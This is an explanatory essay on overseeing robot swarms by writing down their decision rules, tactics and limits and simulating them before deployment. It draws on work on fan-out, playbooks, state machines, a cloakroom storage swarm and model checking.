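# Specifying and simulating a robot swarm's decisions in advance so that people can oversee it

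## Why people cannot follow a swarm as it runs, and the proposal to prepare beforehand

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate toward a shared goal and that people direct as a group. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca lists sea exploration, search and rescue, space missions and defence among the uses. Whatever the use, someone has to answer for what the swarm does, but the robots make many decisions at once, faster than anyone can follow.

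One proposal is for people to learn how a swarm behaves before it is deployed. Engineers write down the robots' decision rules and the limits on what they may do, then run the swarm many times in simulation. The people who will be responsible for the swarm study the results and write guidance for its use. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), a book chapter on responsibility for autonomous weapons, describes the idea in a few lines. Whether it can work depends on research from other fields, mainly swarm engineering, software verification and the psychology of supervising machines.

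### What a swarm is

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, treats a swarm as a way of arranging machines of any kind so that they communicate and coordinate among themselves. The operator steers the whole swarm, or parts of it, and leaves the members to work out the rest, whereas the operator of an ordinary multi-robot system controls each unit separately. Verbruggen calls several drones that attack at the same moment without coordinating "proto-swarms" at most. Kolling, Walker and Chakraborty (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, describe swarms more loosely, as large numbers of robots that collaborate autonomously. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, use a stricter definition, in which the machines must organise themselves and the behaviour of the group must come out of local interactions.

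Explaining that last condition requires two terms. A local rule is an instruction that one robot follows using only what it senses or hears from nearby robots. Emergent behaviour is a group-wide pattern that arises from the robots' interactions and isn't programmed into any single robot. Hussein and colleagues mention an experiment by Howard and others that shows both. Each of 100 robots moved away from other robots and from obstacles, and together they spread out through the entire environment. The coverage resulted from all the robots following this rule at once, although the rule contained no instruction to cover the area.

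In that case it is easy to guess the result from the rule, but often it is not. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, compare robot swarms with ant colonies. A single ant is nearly blind and not very bright, yet a colony forages, builds and carries off large prey. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how the rules for individual robots relate to what the group then does. A person can therefore have the complete program of one robot and still not know what fifty of them will do.

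### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

How much anyone can foresee depends heavily on how the robots determine which robot does what. Scharre (2015) distinguishes four structures in *Commanding the Swarm*, which Verbruggen also uses.

| Structure | How a robot gets its task | Main weakness | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | All robots report to one planner, which assigns each of them a task | Needs high bandwidth; the group depends on the planner | Highest, since one plan covers everybody |
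| Hierarchy | Squad-level controllers direct a few robots each and take orders from the level above | Orders take time to pass down; a squad depends on its controller | High, though several controllers now make choices |
| Consensus | Robots exchange messages and settle the matter by vote or auction | Agreement takes time, and each robot knows only its own surroundings | Lower: people know the procedure but not who will win |
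| Emergent coordination | Each robot reacts to its neighbours, or to traces that others leave in the environment | A good solution may take many rounds of adjustment | Lowest |

The broad division in the last column comes from Verbruggen and Scharre. Verbruggen finds that centralised swarms behave in ways that are easier to plan in advance and that decentralised ones are more unpredictable, and Scharre warns that the specific actions of a fully decentralised swarm may not be predictable. Neither ranks all four, so the finer order is an inference from where decisions are made. In an auction, for instance, each robot might bid according to its distance from a task and its battery charge. An overseer can read the bidding rule in an afternoon, but the winner depends on the robots' positions and charge levels at the moment they bid.

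The features that make a decentralised swarm hard to foresee also make it useful. It has no single point of failure, it keeps working when communications are poor, and engineers can enlarge it easily. If a storm cuts the radio link over a search area, a centrally planned swarm loses contact with its planner, while robots that only watch their neighbours carry on. Verbruggen notes that many swarm roboticists do not count centralised systems as swarms, so by their definition all swarms belong in the lower half of the table.

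Real designs also mix the structures. Scharre describes an arrangement in which nearby robots coordinate by reacting to one another, a central program assigns tasks to squads, and a person makes the strategic choices. He adds that a swarm could switch structures during a mission, for example from central planning to local reaction when bandwidth runs out. Anyone preparing to oversee such a swarm has to understand each structure and the switch between them.

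### Why supervision robot by robot fails

An obvious plan is to give the operator a screen and let them attend to each robot as it needs help. Researchers on human-robot interaction have an estimate of how far this stretches, which they call fan-out: the number of robots one person can run at once. The formula goes back to Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They start from neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it right. (Their own term is interaction effort, because most of it is thinking, which no stopwatch records.) One robot therefore takes up this share of a person's attention:

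attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an operator can leave a robot alone for 50 seconds and each interaction takes 10. Each robot then needs 10 seconds out of every 60, or a sixth of the operator's attention, so the operator can run six. The "plus one" is the first robot. After spending 10 seconds on it, the operator has 50 seconds free, enough for five others at 10 seconds each, and finishes with them just as the first robot needs help again.

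Everything in that minute goes perfectly, which is what the formula assumes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that it applies to identical vehicles that work independently, and that it gives an ideal upper bound. It leaves no room for two robots needing help at once, or for an operator who has not noticed that one of them is in trouble. They add both kinds of delay as waiting time:

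fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example above, 15 seconds of waiting reduces the six robots to three. Cummings and Mitchell applied their version to a simulation in which an operator supervised four unmanned aircraft on a mission against air defences. Counting the waiting lowered predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the system managed itself and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, capacity was 36 per cent below the figure without waiting.

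Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction effort grows with the number of robots. The operator must pick which robot to help, then recall what it was doing and what it can do, and both tasks take longer as the group grows. They suspected that the need to recall this context sets the upper limit on fan-out, no matter how capable the robots are.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze. Their close variant of the formula divided the time a robot stays active after a command by the interaction time. Groups of eight people competed for prize money, with 18 robots available and ten targets to find. With the simplest robots, which stopped at any obstacle, an average of about 1.5 were active at a time. With robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, the average was about 5, rising to about 9 when the maze had fewer obstacles. Nobody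 came near to using all 18, but more capable robots let an operator keep many more active at once.

Olsen and Wood also report a result that bears more directly on swarms. When they tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, which means the operator could not keep even one robot busy all the time. A faster robot reaches its next problem sooner, but the operator still takes just as long to solve it.

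These are old experiments with crude robots, so 9 should not be taken as a limit on what an operator can manage today. Better autonomy lengthens neglect time, so the formula allows more robots. But at 10 seconds per interaction, an operator with a hundred robots must be able to safely ignore each one for 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes. For a thousand, the size of a group of simple robots at Harvard that Scharre describes, the figure is about two and three-quarter hours, which is so long that the operator would hardly be supervising them.

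Swarms also break the assumption that robots are independent. Moving one robot changes what its neighbours sense, so they move too, and an operator who fixes one robot may disturb those around it. A swarm that has just received a command also needs time to settle into its new pattern, and a second command sent too early can leave it worse off than if none had been sent. This contradicts the formula's assumption that a robot does worse the longer people ignore it. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence", and Hussein and colleagues count it among the factors that affect how people and swarms work together.

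For reasons like these, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call direct control of a swarm's individual units "both impossible and counterproductive". They and Scharre agree that the alternative is to command the swarm as a whole. An operator tells it to disperse or to encircle something, or marks places on a map as attractive or repellent, and the robots work out the details. This demands less of the operator's attention, since one command reaches every robot, but it does much less to help the operator understand what the swarm is doing. According to Hussein and colleagues, a swarm's decision cycle is normally orders of magnitude faster than a human's, so between two commands the robots make a great many choices that the operator never sees. Verbruggen adds that, as with other automation, supervisors get bored and inattentive, and in an emergency they need time to work out what state the system is in.

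Removing the operator altogether is unattractive too. Barca lists what an operator contributes: reasoning in messy and changing surroundings, spotting and correcting failures, information that the swarm's sensors cannot pick up, and a willingness to take responsibility when the stakes are high. At least the first three require some idea of what the swarm is doing and why. An operator who cannot get that idea during the mission has to get it beforehand.

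### Devitt's three problems

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, uses an account on which people are responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, knew enough about the circumstances, were capable of making it and could reasonably foresee the consequences. She asks how a commander could meet those conditions for a system that acts faster than any human mind can follow, and she distinguishes three cases.

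Slow systems are the least obvious example of systems that people struggle to follow. An uncrewed vessel on long-range undersea surveillance may do almost nothing for days. The people watching lose concentration and, as a result, their sense of being in charge. Devitt proposes speeding the system up in simulation so that its decisions come fast enough for people to judge whether it meets its objectives and behaves ethically and legally.

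For fast systems, such as automatic defences against a cyberattack, engineers instead slow the simulation down so that people can work through each decision, including the probabilities it is based on.

The remaining case is many systems acting in parallel, and her example is a robot swarm. In a two-sentence proposal, she asks for "a way to decompose swarm decision-making and parameters of actions ahead of operations", so that people have the comprehension and oversight they need. As an illustration, she suggests that testers could run swarms at high speed in simulation, with numerous risks, and show people the varied results to help them develop guidance. An endnote crediting Beth Cardier adds that people also need aggregate models to test what happens when several systems overlap. Two swarms that behave well alone might interfere with each other when they share airspace.

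Devitt returns to preparation at length, but for autonomous systems in general. She discusses training commanders and the contents of an "advance control directive", a document that authorises what a system may do while nobody can intervene. She does not say how to decompose a swarm, or whether the pieces would be single rules, group manoeuvres, or limits on area and time. Nor does she specify which risks to simulate, or how to check that the people who saw the results had understood them. These gaps are no great fault in a chapter that claims only to propose a method, but they mean that most of the method has to come from elsewhere.

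Devitt proposes both speeding simulations up and slowing them down, and the two serve different purposes for a swarm. Fast simulation produces many trials, which show how often things go wrong, but people can follow a single decision only in a slowed simulation, which she recommends for cyber defences. A swarm is both parallel and fast, so its overseers probably need many fast runs to find the troublesome cases and then slow replays of those cases. Devitt does not combine the two methods, though nothing in her argument rules it out.

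She acknowledges that what people agreed in advance may not fully explain emergent behaviour, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy ethical and legal concerns.

### The chain of steps

The proposal for swarms has six steps. They would apply, for example, to a fire service that wants thirty small aircraft to search a damaged warehouse for survivors.

1. Write the rules. Engineers set down what each aircraft does when it meets a wall, a neighbour, a person or a low battery, and the limits within which it must stay.
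2. Work out the group behaviour. From rules for one aircraft they try to establish what thirty will do together, for instance whether they will cover every aisle or bunch up at the entrance.
3. Simulate. They run the search thousands of times with smoke, lost radio contact, failed aircraft and blocked doors.
4. Show people. The officers who will use the swarm study the runs, the bad ones especially.
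5. Write guidance. The officers and engineers record when to use the swarm, how to set it up and what should make them call it back.
6. Deploy. The swarm enters a real warehouse, and somebody answers for what happens there.

Devitt's two sentences outline the first step and the third to the fifth. They omit the second, for which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method. She might reply that simulation is enough, because people can observe the group's behaviour in a run even if nobody can derive it from the rules. That is a fair reply, but a run shows only what happened under the conditions that somebody thought to include.

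The steps also depend on one another, so an early mistake can waste later work. If the simulated aircraft see through smoke better than the real ones, the officers will study a swarm that behaves differently from the real one, and they may write careful guidance for it. Later steps can also reveal problems in earlier ones. An officer who sees the simulated aircraft bunch up at the entrance can send the engineers back to the rules while a change still takes only an afternoon.

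### What it would mean to comprehend a swarm

Devitt wants "appropriate human comprehension", and the phrase could ask for at least three different things.

Understanding a swarm could mean knowing its rules well enough to say what one robot does when its battery is low or when it loses contact with the others. This kind of understanding is the easiest to teach and test. It resembles part of what Devitt expects of commanders, who should know a system's logic, its prepared manoeuvres (which she calls "plays") and the conditions under which it halts.

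Understanding a swarm could mean being able to predict what the group will do. Given a starting arrangement and a building, a person could say roughly where the robots will be in five minutes and what could go wrong. Knowing the rules does not guarantee this. For example, a person may know that the robots keep away from each other and from obstacles, yet fail to foresee that some could drift into the street from a warehouse with its loading doors open. Knowing the rules is not strictly necessary either, since someone who has watched several hundred runs may have a good feel for the group without having read any of the program. If responsibility requires that people can reasonably foresee consequences, as Devitt holds, it depends most on this kind of understanding.

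Or it could mean knowing when not to use the swarm. The officer knows that the aircraft must stay on the ground if the loading doors are open, but perhaps could not explain why. A lorry driver can likewise cross a bridge safely by obeying its weight limit, without knowing how the limit was set. Devitt allows for something similar when she writes that the commander who signs a directive needs intimate knowledge of the system, while senior leaders can rely on a summary of its key decision points and mission parameters. Following such rules is safe as long as whoever set them understood the system, and only in the situations they cover. An officer who knows only the list of prohibitions cannot judge a building that the list does not mention.

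## Writing the swarm's decisions down as rules, tactics and limits

Most of the people who have to oversee a swarm can make little use of its complete program. An officer with an hour to prepare cannot read thousands of lines of code, few of which will matter for the building in question. For Devitt's "decomposing" to help, engineers have to break the decision-making into separate rules, tactics and limits that a person can inspect before use. Engineers who wanted naval officers to run swarms have already had to choose such rules, tactics and limits.

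### From the mission down to the algorithm

Most swarm engineers design from the bottom up. They program a single robot, run a group of them and adjust the program until the group does something useful. In *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability*, a dissertation from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Giles (2018) objects that this produces swarms that suit one mission and that only a specialist programmer can operate. A team at her school had flown 50 small aircraft at once. Their commander, an experienced programmer, gave each part of the swarm one behaviour at a time, which became very demanding once the swarm split into several groups.

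Her alternative, MASC, starts from the mission and works down through five levels. *A mission-based architecture for swarm unmanned systems* (Giles and Giammarco, 2019) uses the same five levels.

| Level | What people write down | Example: a search for a missing boat |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The overall task and its purpose | Search and rescue |
| Phase | A distinct period of the mission | On station, from arrival until fuel runs low or the task ends |
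| Tactic | A named group behaviour for a specific task | Efficient search |
| Play | A simpler manoeuvre or setting that goes into a tactic | Fly an expanding square |
| Algorithm | A step-by-step procedure in the software | Plan a path to the next turning point |

Giles supplies a library of 16 tactics. Many writers use "tactic" and "play" interchangeably, and the plays Devitt expects commanders to know seem closer to Giles's tactics.

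Parameters are numbers that an operator can adjust within a play, not a separate level. In an expanding square, for instance, the swarm starts at the boat's last known position and turns 90 degrees in the same direction after each leg. The legs lengthen in pairs, so if the first is 200 metres, they measure 200, 200, 400, 400 and 600 metres, and so on. The right starting length depends on how old the last sighting is and how fast the boat could be moving, with an allowance for wind and current. The operator enters the starting position, the boat's estimated speed, the search area and a range of altitudes. A coastguard officer could check all of this by hand on a chart.

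Some limits are set by choosing between tactics. In the Defend tactic, the swarm guards a base or a valuable ship by circling with its sensors on and its weapons armed. Giles later added Deter, which is much the same tactic without the weapons, for missions whose rules of engagement forbid armed aircraft. A commander who sees Deter in a plan knows that this part of the mission involves no armed aircraft, without having to look for a weapons setting in the software.

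An operator who chooses a flight pattern may not notice that the choice also changes how the swarm is controlled. For an efficient search, the operator can choose a grid instead of an expanding square. In a grid search, the aircraft jointly select a leader, which assigns each of the others a box to search and receives their reports. This puts a central planner in charge of the swarm and makes the search depend on one aircraft. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish three things that this choice combines: the orders that people give, the architecture that distributes tasks among the robots, and the method the robots use to coordinate as they carry out the tasks. A readable specification would state all three for every tactic.

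MASC offers less at its bottom level, the algorithms. Giles matched existing algorithms to her plays instead of writing new ones, and she acknowledges that much work remains in finding the right one for each play. She also treats the swarm as a single unit to keep the modelling simple. The upper four levels therefore describe what the swarm is supposed to do, and Giles warns that decomposition alone cannot fully explain emergent behaviour.

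She also left out most failures. Her early models had exits for bad weather, changed orders and broken equipment, but she dropped them to concentrate on the playbook. She assumes that each aircraft has its own emergency procedure for a lost radio link, a lost satellite signal, an autopilot fault or a crossed boundary. That may be reasonable for one aircraft, but if twenty lose the link at once and all fly home by the same route, they are following a group behaviour that nobody has written down.

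### State machines and behaviour trees

The robot's own controller also needs a readable form. A common one is the state machine, which can be drawn as states joined by arrows, each labelled with the condition for moving from one state to another. The robot is in exactly one state at a time, and each state has only a few conditions for leaving it, so a reader can start at any state and see which states can follow.

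Each arrow in the diagram is easy to check, but there are soon too many routes through it to check them all. If each state has two ways out, ten changes of state give 1,024 routes for a single robot, and other robots multiply that number. Giles notes that a state machine shows a large part of a system's behaviour on one page but makes it hard to catalogue every combination of events. She therefore also described her missions in Monterey Phoenix, a tool that generates the possible sequences of events, and found a potentially undesirable sequence in a contest between two swarms.

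Behaviour trees are another readable form. The robot runs through the tree from the top many times a second. Some branches are sequences, in which the robot does each item in turn and stops if one fails. Others list options in order of priority, and the robot takes the first that works. For a robot that moves boxes, the top of the tree might be a priority list: if something is too close, turn away; otherwise, if carrying a box, take it to the deposit area; otherwise, if a box is in view, fetch it; otherwise, wander.

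A behaviour tree lists actions in order of priority. Collision avoidance comes first, so a reader sees at once that it overrides everything else. In a state machine, the engineer has to draw an arrow to avoidance from every working state and add a way for the robot to remember what it was doing. But a state machine makes it easier to see what a robot is doing now and what would make it stop, so an overseer who wants to know why a robot is standing still would probably prefer it.

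### A storage swarm written out in full

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied robots for a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. A robot 25 centimetres across drives under a small platform holding a guest's belongings, lifts it and takes it to a deposit area along one wall. The robots wander at random, avoiding obstacles, until they come across what they need.

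The published state machine has three working states (searching, picking up and dropping off), each with its own avoidance state. The version below adapts it by separating carrying from dropping off, treating avoidance as a single overriding rule, and adding time limits, which Abeywickrama and colleagues do not yet include. "Box" means a platform and its load.

| State | What the robot does | What makes it leave | Next state |
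|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Wanders in random directions | It detects a box | Pick up |
| Pick up | Drives under the box and lifts it | The box is up | Carry |
| | | 20 seconds pass without success | Search |
| Carry | Wanders with the box | It reaches the deposit area | Drop off |
| | | 60 seconds pass | Drop off |
| Drop off | Lowers the box and drives out from under it | The robot is clear of the box | Search |

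In every state, a robot that gets too close to a wall or another robot turns away first and then resumes what it was doing.

Three parameters shape how the robots move:

- Time between changes of direction. Abeywickrama and colleagues use 0.4 seconds in their simpler simulation. At the robots' top speed of 2 metres a second, that allows a straight run of 80 centimetres.
- Avoidance margin. Their simulated robots keep an extra 5 centimetres from obstacles. A wider margin makes collisions less likely, but in a crowded room the robots would spend more of their time turning away from each other.
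- Time limit for carrying, here 60 seconds. A short limit frees a robot that cannot find the deposit area, at the price of boxes left in odd places.

The operating limits are the bounds within which people may use the swarm. The first three come from the safety requirements of Abeywickrama and colleagues:

- No robot may enter the red zone in front of the fire exit, 85 by 185 centimetres, at any time.
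- No more than one robot at a time may be in the amber zone, a margin 50 centimetres wide around the red one.
- Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the deposit area, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than 10 seconds.
- At most five robots and three boxes may operate, in a room 3.7 metres square, for 200 seconds at a time.

The last item describes the conditions of their trials and is not one of their requirements. A cautious organiser would keep to those conditions until someone had tested more, which would rule out an event with 50 guests, let alone 10,000.

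With everything on one page, people who have never programmed a robot can look for mistakes. A fire officer might ask what happens when a robot's 60 seconds run out in the amber zone. The robot would put its box down near the exit and drive away without breaking any of the limits, because they apply only to robots. The engineers could fix this by preventing the 60 seconds from running out in the amber zone and by extending the limits to boxes.

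The word "enter" also needs a definition. Abeywickrama and colleagues use a robot's coordinates to determine whether it is in a zone. If the coordinates mark the robot's centre, a robot can count as outside the zone with about half of its body over the red line. The robot's platform is 33 centimetres wide, so it would reach about 16.5 centimetres into the zone.

A more serious gap is that neither the state table nor the published state machine mentions the fire exit. In the published machine, a robot wanders and avoids obstacles wherever it is. Abeywickrama and colleagues deliberately chose requirements for the group that nobody could predict from the robots' controllers alone. Engineers have to test whether the swarm keeps to a limit of this kind, and writing it down does nothing to keep the exit clear. They could turn the limit into a rule by having each robot treat the amber line as a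 wall. The robots recognise objects by printed tags, so tags along the line might work. But the robots then couldn't fetch boxes from behind the line, so the rule would change the task as well as make it safer.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also use the diagram in another way, by replacing each condition with a probability. Let Pa be the chance that a searching robot has to avoid something in the next time step, and Ps the chance that it finds a box if it does not. Then:

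chance of starting to pick up = (1 − Pa) × Ps

chance of continuing to search = (1 − Pa) × (1 − Ps)

If Pa is 0.1 and Ps is 0.05, then in each step the robot has a 4.5 per cent chance of going on to pick up a box, an 85.5 per cent chance of continuing to search and a 10 per cent chance of avoiding something. The conditions in the table are instructions the robot follows, while the probabilities are estimates of how often events occur, which depend on the room and the number of boxes and robots. If someone doubles the number of robots, the instructions stay the same but the estimates are probably wrong.

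### Limits that hold for any number of robots

Swarms change size as robots fail or join, so it helps if people do not have to rewrite the specification each time. The limit on stationary robots is a percentage, so it applies to a swarm of any size, though it is not equally strict for all sizes. In a swarm of five, one stationary robot is already 20 per cent, so none may stop. A swarm of eleven is the smallest that can have one stationary robot, and a swarm of a hundred can have nine. The amber zone has an absolute limit of one robot, which is right because the doorway does not get wider as the swarm grows, but this limit is harder to keep with fifty robots than with five.

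An operator's instructions can also be independent of the swarm's size. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, built a touchscreen on which the operator paints a map, with blue for places to explore and green for places to avoid. Every robot receives the whole map and uses an estimate of where the swarm has already been to try to make the swarm's time in each place proportional to the importance the operator gave it. If the operator makes one hall three times as important as another, the robots should together spend three times as long there, whether there are four of them or forty. The instruction stays in force until the operator changes it. Meyer and colleagues ran the system with up to 50 robots in simulation and with a smaller team outdoors.

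Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, in *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control*, give the mathematics behind the same system. Each robot tries to reduce a mismatch between the picture and the places where the swarm has been:

mismatch = q × Σ Λk (ck − φk)²

Here φk describes the operator's picture and ck describes the swarm's past movements, each broken down into wave patterns numbered k, from broad to fine. Λk is the weight given to each pattern, and q scales the total. Groups of 6, 12 and 24 simulated robots all settled into the three pictures an operator drew. It also doesn't matter which robot starts where, because the formula compares patterns of where robots have been and ignores which robots they were.

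The same specification does not guarantee the same result. Four robots will take longer than forty to cover a building properly, and an operator may not notice that the swarm has shrunk if the picture on the screen still looks right. The formula also counts time, so a robot that crosses a green area quickly adds very little to the mismatch. Meyer and colleagues intend robots to stay out of green areas, but marking a fire exit green seems too weak on its own to keep it clear. In the game, a separate mathematical constraint keeps robots inside the arena, and an exit would probably need a similar one.

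### Four ways to influence a swarm

Verbruggen describes four ways of influencing a swarm, including paint on a map. People can settle some of them in advance much more completely than others.

An operator can switch algorithms by choosing another prepared package of behaviour. Verbruggen expects this to be the most common method on the battlefield, and it is the method a playbook provides. It is also the easiest to specify in advance, because engineers can test every package and the guidance can cover when to use each one. In the cloakroom, a package for closing time might send all the robots back to the deposit area, and the operator would decide only when to start it.

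The effects of changing parameters are less predictable. These include the distance between robots, the radius of the swarm and, where robots vote, a robot's "personality" as a voter. According to Verbruggen, engineers set most parameters during development because it is hard to foresee how changing them will affect the group. A wider avoidance margin might prevent collisions in the middle of the cloakroom but cause a jam at the deposit area. People could fix a tested range in advance, say 5 to 10 centimetres, and let the operator choose any value within it.

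An operator may also steer selected robots, either continuously or with occasional messages, and let the other robots respond to those. Continuous steering requires a fast connection and constant updates on the swarm's state. The steering movements depend on what the operator sees, so nobody can specify them beforehand. Guidance written in advance can still settle who may take control, which robots they may steer and what a robot does if the connection drops during steering.

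Altering the environment changes what the robots react to without changing their programs. Verbruggen's examples are virtual scent marks that indicate whether to explore an area further, beacons that affect only robots within range, and simulated robots that attract or chase the real ones. Fixed marks, such as tags along the amber line, can be in place before the swarm starts. An operator who adds marks during a mission needs to understand closely how the swarm might respond, so Verbruggen considers this method less suitable for novices.

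Much of this influence is indirect, even with the prepared packages. Programmers usually develop these packages by making small changes and running experiments until the group does what they want. A tactic called "efficient search" is therefore a behaviour that was efficient in those experiments. Anyone who selects it from a menu should know which conditions the experiments covered, since the name does not specify them.

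### Controllers that nobody wrote by hand

In the approaches described so far, a person writes every rule. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, distinguish this older practice from automatic design, in which engineers specify the task and an optimisation program searches for control software that performs it well. Whether people can read that software depends on what the program was allowed to build.

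In modular methods, of which AutoMoDe is a well-known family, the program selects simple behaviours from a ready-made set, such as wandering or moving towards neighbours, links them by conditions and adjusts their parameters. The result can be a state machine much like the one for the cloakroom. People can inspect it in the same way but may still not understand it, because an optimiser keeps whatever scores well. For example, a robot might stop wandering with a probability of 0.13 when it has three neighbours, and nobody could say why, whereas a person who had written that rule could at least be asked.

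A neural network turns sensor readings into motor commands through numerical weights that an optimiser adjusts, so people have no rules to inspect. Even a tiny network with ten inputs, twenty internal units and two outputs has 240 connections, each with its own weight, and no single weight stands for "keep away from the fire exit". People can only watch what the robots do in many situations and draw conclusions.

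Engineers can still write down limits. They could place a short, readable program between the network and the motors to stop any robot at the amber line, whatever the network commands. The overseers would then know that no robot will cross the line, provided that it can tell where the line is. They still could not explain why a robot went towards the exit, or predict whether twenty robots will end up waiting along the line.

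A language model can also write a controller from a description in ordinary words. If it produces program code, people can check it as they would a colleague's, by reading it, drawing its states and running it in simulation. Writing the code now takes minutes but checking it takes as long as before, which makes it tempting to skip the check. The description can be ambiguous too. "Keep the exit clear" could become a rule against stopping at the exit or a rule against going near it, and both programs might look sensible to a reader who did not know which one the fire officer meant. Since the model may produce different code when someone repeats the request, approval would have to apply to one exact version. It might be safer to let the model only choose and connect tactics that engineers have already tested. The reviewer would then have only about a page to read, although new combinations would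 still need testing.

Garzón Ramos and Hauert ask whether a swarm in the open world should follow fixed rules or learn and adapt, a question that affects all of these methods. They point to experiments in which robots generate new control software on board. Such a swarm might cope better with surprises, but it would no longer follow the rules that people approved beforehand. People could then approve in advance only the limits on what the robots may change, such as a tested range for a parameter.

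### Whose intentions a playbook contains

Verbruggen objects to playbooks even when engineers have written and tested every tactic in them. The actions a playbook offers reflect its designers' intentions, not the operator's. She regards this as a tactical disadvantage because it restricts what the operator can do when the situation changes during a mission. Meyer and colleagues make a similar complaint about interfaces that only let users select predefined behaviours. The objection raises a harder problem for responsibility. If a commander picks the least bad of five options that somebody else devised years earlier, it is not obvious that the swarm is doing what the commander decided.

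Designers of playbooks can reply that operators do more than choose plays. In MASC, operators put tactics in order, divide the swarm between them and set the parameters of each play. Giles asked military participants to assemble a plan from the playbook for a fictional mission against smugglers. All of them did so in under an hour, without training and with few errors. *Behavioral Composition for Heterogeneous Swarms* (Reimer, 2022) continues this work by composing mission-specific tactics from reusable plays. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes RISE, a control system with similar aims that uses the tactics, primitives and algorithms of OFFSET, a US military research programme on swarms. RISE's designers wanted one operator to be able to control hundreds of robots through high-level commands and build new tactics without programming.

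Verbruggen's comparison of two missile defence systems supports the reply. Before each mission with the naval system Aegis, commanders create a specific doctrine that sets out the possible modes and limits their use. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose between several pre-programmed modes on a display. She reports the argument that Aegis captures the commander's intent, while Patriot captures the intent of its designers and testers. Both systems rely on preparation, so whether preparation takes the decision away from the commander depends on who does it and how close to the mission.

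Commanders can roughly foresee the effect of narrowing the conditions under which Aegis may fire, but they often cannot predict what changing the spacing in a swarm will do. For this reason, engineers usually set swarm parameters such as spacing themselves. The participants in Giles's exercise showed that they could write a plan, but the exercise did not test whether they could predict what a swarm would do with it. She says an interactive simulation, in which people can try out combinations of tactics, is crucial to further progress.

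Letting operators combine tactics also multiplies the number of plans people would have to study. Giles's 16 tactics include 14 besides those for flying out and flying home. An operator who puts three of these 14 in order, with repeats allowed, has 2,744 possible plans. If each tactic has three parameters with five settings each, there are more than five billion. Most of these plans would be silly and many would be nearly identical, but nobody could have watched them all. A playbook with a few fixed tactics is easier to understand in advance because it leaves the operator less to decide.

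As a reasonable compromise, operators could compose the plan themselves before deployment, within tested ranges, and then run that plan in simulation. The intentions in it would be largely theirs, and they would have seen some of the consequences. This does not meet the other half of Verbruggen's objection, which concerns changes during the mission. Giles took part in a 2017 contest between swarms from US military academies, where engagements were over quickly. The teams that gained an advantage had chained several behaviours together, each triggered by something the opponent did. When engagements are that fast, operators have to put their intentions in the plan before take-off, including what to do if the plan turns out to be wrong. Less has to be settled in advance for a cloakroom swarm, because the operator can stop the robots and ask the guests to wait.

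## Working out group behaviour from one robot's rules

A reader of the cloakroom swarm's one-page specification can tell what a robot does when it detects a box, gets too close to a wall or runs out of time, but not how many boxes five robots will store in 200 seconds or whether they will jam at the deposit area. This is the main reason to doubt decomposition. Engineers can work out group behaviour from the robots' rules, but the exact methods only work for small or simple swarms, and the others leave information out.

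### Feedback, chance and crowding

Suppose two cloakroom robots get too close and one turns away, into the path of a third. The third robot also turns and cuts off the first. Each turn follows the avoidance rule, but nobody could tell from the rule where the three robots will end up.

Timing makes it harder to work out group behaviour from one robot's rules. Limsila, Sharma and Garcia (2025), in *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms*, built a swarm of three robots that wander in search of an object. The robot that finds it plans a path for each of the three, and they converge on the object and carry it away together. The program allows for only one robot finding the object, so if two detect it at once, both take charge and the swarm enters a state its designers never intended. This happened in simulation and more often on the physical robots,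 whose timing varied much more. Limsila and colleagues then changed the program so that robots that find the object at the same time agree on which of them will plan, and they saw no more faults in simulation or on the physical robots. Someone reading one robot's program would have found the fault only if they had thought of two robots detecting the object at once.

Chance can also decide the outcome. Brown, Kerman and Goodrich (2014), in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, simulated 100 robots that move away from very close neighbours, line up with neighbours within a certain distance and move towards any others they detect. Starting from random positions with the same rules and settings, the group sometimes became a flock with a common heading and sometimes a ring circling a fixed centre. The two outcomes were about equally likely when the distance for lining up was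 8 units. The group's past also mattered, because a flock stayed a flock as Brown and colleagues reduced this distance step by step, until it reached zero. A person who knows the rules and current settings may therefore also need to know what the group was doing before.

Adding robots can reduce the number of pick-ups if the room becomes too crowded. In the cloakroom formula, a searching robot's chance of starting a pick-up at each step is (1 − Pa) × Ps, where Pa is the chance of having to avoid something and Ps is the chance of finding a box. Suppose Ps stays at 0.05 and every other robot in the room adds 0.02 to Pa. If all the robots are searching, ten of them start an average of 0.41 pick-ups per step between them and twenty start 0.62, but forty start only 0.44 because each spends 78 per cent of its time avoiding others. The 0.02 is invented for this example, and the robots' rules do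 not contain the real figure.

### Checking every state

Model checking is a thorough way to look for such problems. A model checker starts from the swarm's initial state and repeatedly works out every state that could come next, until it finds no new ones. If it finds a violation of a requirement, such as a robot in the red zone, it prints the steps that led there. If it finds none, the requirement holds in the model for every possible order of events, which no number of test runs can establish.

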